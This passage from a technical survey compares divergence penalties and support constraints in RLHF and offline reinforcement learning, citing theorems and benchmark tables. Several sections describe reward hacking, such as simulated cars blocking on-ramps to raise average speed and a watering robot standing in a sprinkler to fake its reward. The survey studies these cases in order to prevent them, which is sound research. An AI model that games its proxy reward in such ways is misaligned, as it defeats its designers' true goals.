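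The "true reward" in this theorem is whatever reward explains the labellers' choices. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment, labellers preferred copied sentences, so more comparisons would have led the reward model to assign copying a high reward with less uncertainty. The theorem would then guarantee a policy that does well by the labellers' standard, even though that standard mistakenly favours copying.

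The Bradley–Terry assumption also matters because it rules out cyclic preferences, and real people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find one. In their example, one such policy has a density ratio of at most 2, yet no algorithm can reliably find a good approximation to such a policy, however many comparisons it sees. A version of χPO that plays against itself has a guarantee, but the data must also cover good responses to other policies.

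### Tests on summaries and chat

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset of Reddit posts, starting from the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
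| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At each method's best setting, the difference between them is smaller than the standard errors. χPO's advantage appears when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long. As in the Rényi experiments, some of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty at the same β, since χPO adds a term to KL. Its policies also stayed much closer to the reference in KL.

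Developers often train on responses that their own model didn't write. UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. The density ratio in the error bound should then be measured against the mixture of models that wrote the responses, but the developer usually can't compute that mixture's probabilities. χPO measures the ratio against the developer's starting model, so its guarantee no longer applies.

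This is the main objection in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). The paper's alternative, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then bases each response's probability on the lowest rating among these policies, which favours responses that are likely under all of them. The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage and doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses, but it applies only when rewards are learned separately for every prompt and response, which is unrealistic for language models.

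On UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the data and the starting model, but averaging out the quirks of several policies might help even without a mismatch. χPO's win rate was still about ten points higher than DPO+SFT's on Mistral-7B, where neither method had a guarantee.

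### Proxies that only correlate with the goal

More data wouldn't correct a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, which is the reference here. They say *reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In their traffic simulator, a policy that maximised average speed made autonomous cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

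To see what the correlation guarantees, rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then

U = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) W

where W is uncorrelated with V and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ², so

E_π[V] ≥ (1/ρ) × (E_π[U] − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²)

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ² either. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only when the policy's proxy gain is a large enough fraction of that maximum. The required fraction is 44% if ρ is 0.9, 87% if ρ is 0.5 and 95% if ρ is 0.3.

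In a one-step problem, the best policy under a strong chi-squared penalty has a density ratio that increases linearly with U, which achieves 100%. A small enough move in this direction therefore improves the true reward for any positive ρ. When actions affect later situations, a policy can't freely choose how often each situation occurs, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

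The theorem also assumes that the policy never does anything that the base policy never does. A correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour gives no information about other behaviour, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The chi-squared divergence is infinite for any policy that breaks this assumption, so the guarantee already includes a support constraint.

### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

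The chi-squared divergence in this theorem compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The divergence used in RLHF usually compares only the probabilities of actions in a given situation. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, but they can differ greatly over many steps.

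Suppose one action causes a permanent failure. At each step, the base policy takes it 0.1% of the time and a new policy takes it 1% of the time. The KL between their actions is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the base policy has failed 9.5% of the time and the new policy 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range.

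They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward. Occupancy penalties can, but are harder to compute. Their method, ORPO, trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and uses its output to estimate the density ratio. The penalty is a multiple of √χ², as in the bound.

### Results in five environments

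Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator, RLHF, and a small grid world. The pandemic simulator's proxy leaves out the political consequences of lockdowns, and the RLHF experiment uses a larger reward model as the true reward. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

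| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
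| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In RLHF, having a penalty mattered far more than which divergence it used. Removing the penalty lowered the score by more than 7, while chi-squared scored only 0.13 higher than KL (16.94 ± 0.07 versus 16.81 ± 0.27, where ± is the standard deviation across runs). That difference is less than half of KL's standard deviation, although chi-squared's results varied less between runs.

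In the glucose simulator, whether the penalty compared actions alone or both states and actions also mattered more than which divergence it used. Both penalties on states and actions improved on the base policy by about a third, while neither action penalty beat it. Chi-squared beat KL most clearly in the grid world, where both of its occupancy penalties led KL's by at least 2 points.

KL had the higher median in 5 of the 13 direct comparisons. The best pandemic result of any proxy-trained policy came from KL on states, at −10.24 ± 0.54, against −10.68 ± 0.15 for chi-squared. KL on states also had the higher median in traffic, but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. KL's other three wins were with action penalties, by small margins.

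Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve when the true reward is known. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that choosing the strength this way is impossible in a real application, where the true reward is unknown.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

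Liu and colleagues also object that ORPO trains against a single proxy, although many different true rewards would have the same correlation with it. They find the worst of these rewards for each policy and then choose the policy that does best against its own worst case. On the rescaled rewards, the worst-case gain is

ρu − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − u²), where u = E_π[U]

This bound is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues' for the same policy. If ρ is 0.5, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain u is 0.3, the old bound allows the true reward to fall by 0.27 standard deviations and the new one by 0.20. But both bounds cross zero where u equals √(1 − ρ²) √χ², so the new bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy that the old one didn't. It does give a better ranking of policies, including those that might do harm.

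The method still needs a value for ρ, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, as expected given that they were trained for that goal, and remained competitive on the true reward.

A chi-squared penalty can lose its built-in support constraint when a learned network estimates the density ratio. In some environments, ORPO's policies visited states that the base policy never reached, even though the penalty there should have been infinite. The network had received too few updates, so its estimates stayed finite. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return. The researchers saw no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but they caution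 that the network may have failed to detect them.

### Guarantees for KL with a cautious reward

A KL penalty can also have a guarantee under single-policy coverage if the reward estimate is pessimistic. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a margin from each estimated reward, with a larger margin where data are scarce, and then applies an ordinary KL penalty. In the four-response problem with n = 1,000, if the learner observed rewards directly, the margin for a2 would be about 30 times the margin for a0 and larger than the range of rewards, so the optimisation would not favour a2.

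With this change, halving the shortfall takes about twice as much data, whereas Huang and colleagues' bound requires four times as much. Zhao and colleagues also prove that for KL, the amount of data needed must grow with the best policy's coverage coefficient. For chi-squared, they find that the amount does not depend on coverage, even without a margin, because the penalty keeps both the learned policy and the best policy close to the reference.

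Unlike Huang and colleagues' theorem, these results measure the shortfall in the penalised objective, reward minus penalty, so the target is itself a policy that stays near the reference. A policy can match that target and still earn much less true reward than a well-covered policy further from the reference. The absence of a coverage term for chi-squared therefore doesn't mean that the penalty can replace missing data.

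Later work supports the view that KL must be combined with pessimism. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that without pessimism, the known fast rates for reverse KL either require all-policy coverage or include a factor exponential in 1/β. It also proves a fast rate for forward KL using a pessimistic reward. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds that pessimism removes an explicit exponential factor in multi-step problems. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision example in which KL with an ordinary reward estimate fails under single-policy coverage, even though the learner observes rewards directly rather than comparisons.

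The difference between the penalties is small when the policy can't move far from the reference. For density ratios close to 1, KL is about half chi-squared, so an engineer could replace one penalty with the other by adjusting β. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) makes the similar point that KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but the gap is well controlled when the available policies stay near the reference. This may be why the two divergences did about equally well in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

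The choice of divergence also seems to matter less when the learner can keep collecting feedback on its own outputs. If the policy moves towards an overrated response, the next round of feedback can correct the reward. Wu and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the total shortfall in the penalised objective over T rounds grows only like log T for a range of f-divergences, including reverse KL and the mixture that χPO uses. The divergence affects only a constant factor.

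## When is it enough to stay inside the support of the data?

Staying inside the support is enough when the learner can accurately estimate the value of every action in the data, including the rare ones. A density penalty is then mostly harmful, because it pulls the policy towards actions that are common in the data, whether or not they are good. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the data often come from partly trained controllers or from many people of varying skill.

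### A good action that the data rarely contain

Suppose the recorded policy chooses between two actions in some situation. It takes the better one 1% of the time, and that action's long-run value is 1 unit higher. Under a reverse KL penalty with β = 1, the optimal policy takes the better action about 2.7% of the time. Raising that to 50% requires exp(1/β) = 99, which means lowering β to about 0.22.

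If we keep β at 1 but ignore how often each action appears in the data, every action in the support gets a weight of exp(Q/β), where Q is its estimated long-run value. The better action's share becomes e/(1 + e), or 73%. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces this rule, called the *in-sample softmax*, and shows that it approaches the best action in the data as β falls. It is also the best policy under a reverse KL penalty if we replace the reference with one that takes every supported action equally often.

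The method trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each record by exp(Q/β) divided by the action's probability in the data. If the data contain 100 records of this situation, the single record of the better action gets 73% of the total weight.

Alongside density and support constraints, Mao and colleagues distinguish a third kind, the sample constraint. In symbols, where s is the situation and a is an action, the three are:

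- density constraint: D(π, π0) ≤ ε
- support constraint: choose only from {a : π0(a|s) > ε}
- sample constraint: choose only from {a : (s, a) is in the dataset}

They also prove a limit on what a density constraint allows. Let η be a policy's expected total reward, R_max the largest reward for one step, and γ the discount factor, by which each step counts for less than the one before. If either direction of KL is at most 2ε, or the total variation distance is at most √ε, then

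η(π) ≤ η(π0) + 2R_max √ε/(1 − γ)²

The policy can therefore beat the recorded one by only a limited amount, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the bound is below the highest total reward any policy could earn only when the KL limit is under about 0.00005 nats. The two-action example gives a better idea of the size of the effect, because there a policy within 0.1 nats of the data can take the better action at most 8% of the time.

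### BEAR, and whether support made the difference

An overestimate for one unrecorded action can also distort an offline learner's other estimates. The learner usually estimates an action's value as the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, so the error passes back to earlier situations. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) demonstrated this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with data from an expert policy. A standard algorithm's value estimates became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and larger datasets didn't fix the problem.

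They argued for constraining a policy's support but not its density. Their bound on the policy's shortfall has one term for good actions that the constraint forbids and another for errors in situations that the data rarely cover. Raising the support threshold increases the first term and reduces the second. The theorem is more useful as a description of this trade-off than as a guarantee. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the rarest situation the policy can reach makes up 0.1% of the data, the coverage factor in the second term could grow about 99,000-fold under the theorem.

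The BEAR algorithm uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a few actions drawn from the policy with a few drawn from a model of the data. The MMD compares how similar actions are within each group with how similar they are between the groups. With unlimited samples, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so limiting it would be a density constraint. With four or five samples, it can't distinguish the distributions' shapes and rises mainly when actions are far from the data. In simulations with ten samples or fewer, samples from a flat distribution over a bell curve's range could score slightly closer to the bell curve than a second set of samples from the bell curve itself.

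On data from half-trained policies, BEAR clearly outperformed earlier methods. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the MMD with KL and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The KL version learned faster on HalfCheetah but did worse on two other robots, Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, couldn't reproduce that advantage. They built a common framework, BRAC, so that they could change one component at a time. They compared MMD, two versions of KL and the Wasserstein distance, tuning each separately over six learning rates and five penalty strengths. The next table shows the average return for each over five datasets per robot, with the penalty included in the value estimates.

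| Robot | Half-trained policy | BEAR | MMD penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 2,015 | 2,684 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 5,326 | 6,300 | 6,169 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 1,476 | 2,036 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 2,536 | 3,090 | 3,096 |

Wu, Tucker and Nachum found that MMD led KL by 5% on Ant and 2% on HalfCheetah, KL led by 17% on Hopper, and the two tied on Walker2d. They also found that KL misleadingly looked worse than MMD if they reused the settings they had tuned for MMD.

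BEAR may in effect have been applying a large penalty rather than enforcing a constraint. At its recommended threshold, the multiplier on the MMD kept rising throughout training, which means that the policy almost never satisfied the limit. A later paper, *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adds that the case for using a sampled MMD as a support constraint is largely empirical, and reports unstable value estimates on some narrow datasets.

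In the BRAC experiments, Wu, Tucker and Nachum also briefly tried divergences designed to match support, but found no clear benefit. They suspected that noise in the recorded policies had led the robots into more varied situations without adding much variety to the actions taken in each one. They expected the distinction between support and density to matter more in problems with few situations, such as the two-action example.

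### A threshold that turns into a penalty

SPOT applies the density threshold more directly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the requirement that log π0(a|s) exceed a threshold for the policy's action in every situation. Enforcing a separate constraint in each situation is impractical, so they require it only on average and then turn the average into a penalty. The policy maximises

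Q(s, a) + λ log π0(a|s)

With this change, an action's frequency in the data matters again. In the two-action example, the log-probability is −0.01 for the common action and −4.61 for the better one. SPOT therefore always takes the better action when λ is below 0.22 and never takes it when λ is above that. The KL policy takes the better action half the time when β is also 0.22, because both thresholds equal the difference in value divided by log 99.

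SPOT still performed well. On nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark in which an expert policy scores about 100 on each dataset, it totalled 773.0, compared with 698.5 for the best earlier method in the comparison. TD3+BC, which uses the same base algorithm and penalises the squared distance from recorded actions, totalled 677.4. If SPOT modelled the data at each situation as a bell curve of fixed width, its penalty would also be a squared distance, measured from the average recorded action. Much of its advantage probably comes from its more flexible model of the data, and its scores fell when the team substituted a bell curve. The team also chose λ by running trials in the simulator, which a learner with only a fixed record couldn't do.

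### When some situations need a tighter constraint than others

A single penalty strength has to work in every situation. Suppose the two-action choice arises in a wide room, and elsewhere there is a narrow corridor where one in 10,000 actions in the data steers into the wall. The learner overestimates the value of hitting the wall, putting it 2 units above the value of going straight. At β = 1, a KL-penalised policy hits the wall only 0.07% of the time, but it takes the better action in the room only 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.22, it takes the better action about half the time, but it also hits the wall about half the time. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.1% allows the better action in the room and forbids steering into the wall.

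Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, built a maze with this structure. The recorded moves were mostly sensible in the corridors and close to random in the rooms. Policies trained with AWR and CQL, two methods that keep the policy's density close to the data's, got stuck in the rooms. When the team weakened the constraint, the policies hit the walls in the corridors.

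To measure how unevenly a policy departs from the data, Singh and colleagues define *differential concentrability*:

C = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²]

Here D(s) is the policy's divergence from the data in situation s, μ(s) is how often the data contain that situation, and the average is over pairs of situations the policy visits. For independent pairs, C is twice the variance of √(D/μ). The paper proves that when C is large, a density-constrained policy must either give up most of its possible improvement or risk doing worse than the recorded policy, even at the best penalty strength.

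Their remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. In a simple tabular problem, one round of CQL training lowers an action's estimate by a multiple of π/π0 − 1. The average reduction over the policy's own actions is a multiple of the chi-squared divergence. CQL also raises the estimates of poor actions that are common in the data. ReDS trains another distribution to find these actions and lowers their estimates too, which cancels the increase. ReDS succeeded in the maze 80% of the time.

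The team then recorded new data in AntMaze, a D4RL task in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. In two "noisy" datasets, the randomness of the recorded actions varied by region, and in two "biased" ones, the recorded policy took certain routes more often. The policy's divergence from the data varied across situations with a standard deviation of 18 on the noisy datasets and 9 on the biased ones, compared with 2 on the original D4RL data. Each method kept its D4RL settings, and the team selected the best checkpoint using true scores. On the noisy datasets, ReDS scored 73 and 53, and CQL scored 55 and 42. On the biased ones, ReDS scored 74 and 45, and CQL scored 73 and 50. BEAR scored zero on all four, so a method described as a support constraint may still fail on data that suit one.

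Singh and colleagues suggest that density constraints do well on D4RL because its data are about equally varied across states. That would also help explain why the BRAC experiments found little difference between penalties.

### Recent methods

**A flat penalty outside the support.** Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPOT still favours common actions. Their method, OSC, applies a fixed penalty λ to every action below the density threshold and none to actions above it. In the two-action example with a threshold of 0.1%, OSC chooses the better action at any λ. But because λ is finite, OSC still chooses an unsupported action if the learner overestimates its value by enough, and small values of λ performed poorly in their tests.

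They illustrate the difference with a grid in which the agent must alternate between moving right and moving down, and the correct move becomes rarer in the data nearer the goal. The policy trained with BRAC's KL penalty also made the correct move less often as it approached the goal. SPOT chose correctly at first, then failed once the correct move became too rare in the data, as its all-or-nothing threshold in the two-action example would suggest.

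On the nine locomotion datasets, OSC scored a total of 818.2, compared with SPOT's 773.0. Part of that gain came from a better model of the data, but in an ablation where both methods used the same density model, OSC's flat penalty still outperformed SPOT's sloping one on every dataset tested. With SPOT's less accurate density model, OSC did poorly on many of them, because a small error near the threshold switches the whole penalty on or off.

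**Neighbourhoods of recorded actions.** Mao and colleagues avoid modelling the data's density. Their method, ANQ, lets the learner choose any action within a certain distance of a recorded one:

{a′ : ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ ε exp(−αA(s, a)), (s, a) is in the dataset}

A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the amount by which the recorded action's value exceeds the average for that situation, and α controls how much the radius depends on it. The learner can search widely around poor actions but must stay close to good ones. One network finds the best small change to each recorded action, and another estimates the highest value among the changed actions.

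With enough records of one situation, these neighbourhoods provably approximate the support. The number of records required grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. For a robot with eight joints, halving the radius multiplies the number required by about 256. A robot also rarely returns to exactly the same situation, so in practice each neighbourhood set may come from a single recorded action. The method then depends on the network giving similar outputs for similar situations.

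ANQ scored a total of 1,194.5 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 1,139.9 for SPOT. On six AntMaze datasets, ANQ scored 441.6, IQL, which uses a sample constraint, scored 392.4, and SPOT scored 359.6. The algorithms differ in more than their constraints, so these totals do not isolate the constraint's effect. A more controlled test changed only the weight that limits the size of ANQ's neighbourhoods. As the neighbourhoods grew, performance rose and then fell, and in some runs the value estimates diverged.

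**A dial between the constraints.** Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the different constraints on one scale. Their best policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s)^w exp(Q(s, a)/β)

At w = 0 this is the in-sample softmax, and at w = 1 it is the KL policy. As w grows further, the policy comes to imitate the most common recorded actions regardless of their value. The two-action example at β = 1 shows the range:

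| w | Share of the better action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.03% |

Above about w = 1.22, the policy takes the better action less often than that action appears in the data. At w = 0, the reference drops out of the formula, and the policy stays inside the support only because training uses recorded actions.

The ACPO algorithm adjusts w during training. It requires the policy's actions to have at least a certain average log-probability under the data, raising w when they fall short and lowering it otherwise. An engineer therefore chooses this target instead of w. ACPO totalled 802.7 on the nine locomotion datasets, and on AntMaze it scored 432.0, slightly behind two methods based on diffusion models.

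Han and colleagues also compared ACPO with versions that fixed w at 0, at 1 or at a very high value, without changing how the learner estimates values. ACPO did best on all six datasets they tried. It often raised w early in training, when the value estimates were least reliable, and lowered it later. A fixed support constraint was therefore too loose for at least part of training, even though the rewards in the data were correct.

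### Errors that a support constraint lets through

A support constraint doesn't limit how much probability the policy can move to one action inside the support. Kumar and colleagues defend this by arguing that a powerful network should have low error throughout the support, so it matters whether an action appears in the data but not how often. OSC's own results cast doubt on that assumption. Performance fell when the team set the threshold too low, and they attributed the drop to larger value errors for rare actions.

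Luck alone can cause such errors. Suppose the data contain 1,000 records of one situation, with one reliable action taken 990 times and ten others taken once each. Each of the ten is worse by 1 unit on average, but its individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the reliable action is 82%. When that happens, a learner that takes the best-looking action in the support will choose one of the ten every time, so its average loss is 0.82 units. A KL penalty with β = 1 gives the ten actions a combined probability of about 0.6%, which reduces the average loss to 0.006 units.

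Raising the threshold above 0.1% would exclude all ten, but a probability threshold is an indirect way to require enough evidence. An action with a probability of 1% has about one record in a dataset of 100 and about 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, and the support constraint treats both cases alike. If k equally good actions each have at least m records, the highest average result among them exceeds their true value by at most about σ√((2 log k)/m), where σ is the standard deviation of individual results. For ten actions and σ = 1, this bound is about 2.1 with one record each and 0.2 with a hundred.

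More records don't help if the reward itself is wrong. In the earlier chi-squared example, utility is standard normal and the proxy's independent error has a tail of t⁻³. Suppose the support contains a million outputs. A support constraint lets the optimiser always produce the one with the highest proxy reward. That output's proxy reward is well over 100 on average, but its utility is only about 0.04 above the mean, compared with nearly 5 if the proxy had no error. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 allows far less optimisation but was enough to gain 0.24, about six times as much.

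D4RL's locomotion tasks rarely expose these weaknesses. The recorded rewards are the true ones, and the simulated physics is predictable, so an action that worked once will usually work again. NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with simulated industrial and medical tasks, adds delays, outside disturbances and smaller datasets. In Han and colleagues' comparison on its seven tasks, copying the data scored 435.0. Of the six earlier methods that try to improve on the data, only TD3+BC, whose penalty pulls the policy directly towards recorded actions, scored higher than copying, with 448.6. ACPO scored 512.2.

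### When frequency is a guide to quality

How often an action appears in the data is useful information if the people or programs that produced the data tended to choose good actions. The next table uses Mao and colleagues' results to compare datasets of different quality, with scores summed over three robots. The "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, the "medium-replay" data were collected while such a policy was learning, and the "medium-expert" data combine the medium data with expert data.

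| Data | TD3+BC (density) | IQL (sample) | SPOT (support) | ANQ (neighbourhood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.1 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 67.2 |
| Medium | 191.3 | 191.9 | 230.8 | 245.6 |
| Medium-replay | 187.3 | 212.7 | 244.0 | 249.7 |
| Medium-expert | 298.8 | 287.8 | 298.2 | 312.9 |
| Expert | 314.7 | 314.3 | 315.7 | 319.1 |

With expert data, all four methods score within 5 points of one another. SPOT leads TD3+BC by about 40 points with medium data and about 57 with medium-replay data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021) reports a similar pattern within a single method, where a stronger pull towards the data made results more stable on expert datasets and worse on medium ones.

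In data from random exploration, how often an action appears is no evidence of how good it is. In data from many people, it may reflect how many of them share a habit. Singh and colleagues give the example of drivers, nearly all of whom stop at a red light, while many hesitate or merge dangerously when joining a motorway. Stopping at the light is both common and right, but a quick, safe merge may be rare because it takes skill, and a density penalty would discourage the policy from choosing it.

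An action may also be rare because experienced people avoid it for good reason. An engineer can partly check this by comparing the recorded results of common and rare actions in similar situations. A density penalty preserves useful judgement if the common actions did better, but mostly preserves habit if they didn't. The check covers only recorded results and needs enough examples of the rare actions to tell a good choice from a lucky one.

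## What is the support of a learned model?

A support constraint needs a boundary between what the data contain and what they don't, and a learned model doesn't provide one. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero because its last step is a *softmax*, which takes the exponential of each token's score, giving a positive number, and divides it by the total. A rule that keeps the policy inside the model's support, taken literally, therefore doesn't exclude any output.

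Training also discourages probabilities of zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the training loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a word that then appears. The model therefore learns to give a little probability even to words that nothing in the context suggests. They describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. Recovering the true distribution's support requires guessing which words get their probability only from the smoothing.

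### Thresholds on text

The simplest substitute is a minimum probability for the whole output. But each token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long texts are improbable however ordinary they are. Suppose that a model gives four replies these log-probabilities, in nats:

| Reply | Tokens | Total | Average per token | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 300 | −600 | −2 | −9 |
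| Random tokens | 30 | −450 | −15 | −20 |
| "the" repeated | 60 | −18 | −0.3 | −7 |
| Empty (end marker only) | 1 | −13.8 | −13.8 | −13.8 |

A threshold of −500 on the total rejects the ordinary answer and accepts the other three. A threshold low enough to accept the ordinary answer still accepts the other three.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the bias towards short replies. A threshold of −3 on this average accepts the ordinary answer and rejects the random tokens and the empty reply, but it also accepts the repetition, because after a few repeats the model gives further repeats high probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a similar example, a translation model that copies its input one time in a billion. If the sentence is long enough, the copy is more probable than any single correct translation, and adjusting for length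 doesn't help because the copy is about as long as a real translation.

A threshold can also apply to each token separately, as it already does in *truncated sampling*, which removes unlikely tokens at each step before drawing one. A minimum probability of 0.0003, or −8.1 nats, rejects the ordinary answer because of one rare word and accepts the repetition. Most long texts would be rejected for the same reason. If 1% of the model's probability at each step lies below the threshold, 95% of the 300-token texts that the model itself writes will contain a forbidden token.

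Hewitt and colleagues show that it is hard to choose a rule that works in every context. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 excludes every other continuation. A fixed minimum probability avoids this, but after "The", thousands of words are reasonable and many of them fall below the minimum. Their rule lowers the minimum when predictions are more spread out. With their suggested setting, the minimum is 0.0009 when one word dominates and about 0.000003 when 10,000 words are equally likely.

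*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a high enough threshold guarantees that every remaining token is in the true support. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a fraction u. Probabilities add up to 1, so the model's overestimates can't add up to more than u, and any token it gives a probability above u must have a true probability above zero. But a threshold of 0.0003 guarantees this only if the model never underestimates any token by more than 0.03% of its true probability. If it sometimes underestimates by 10%, the threshold has to be 0.1, which would exclude a great deal of normal writing. And if the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one.

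These rules were also designed for sampling, which is less demanding than optimisation. A sampler picks a token of probability 0.001 about once in a thousand tries, but an optimiser can pick such a token at every step. After 100 such steps, it has written a text with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ without breaking the rule.

### Typical outputs and most probable outputs

A more probable output is not always more like the data, although all these thresholds rely on that assumption. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for generating text, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads. But there are about 10²⁹ sequences with 51 heads, so together they come up 8% of the time, while 100 heads practically never does. Over many flips,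 nearly every sequence the coin produces belongs to the *typical set*, the set of outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average, but the most probable sequence need not belong to it.

Language models can also assign their highest probability to an empty reply. Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most probable reply to each of 1,000 prompts under LLaMA-7B, an open model. That reply was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. For two versions of the model trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts.

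Better training wouldn't necessarily fix this. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a dataset that occasionally contains one of ten bad ones instead. Unless the bad abstracts made up less than 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data, a perfect model of this dataset would give a bad abstract the highest probability, because the probability of a good abstract is split among so many versions.

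Reverse KL ranks policies for the coin correctly. A policy that always produces 100 heads has a KL of 67 nats from the coin, and a policy that flips the coin has a KL of zero. A threshold on log-probability ranks them in the opposite order, because it scores one outcome at a time and does not measure how varied the policy is.

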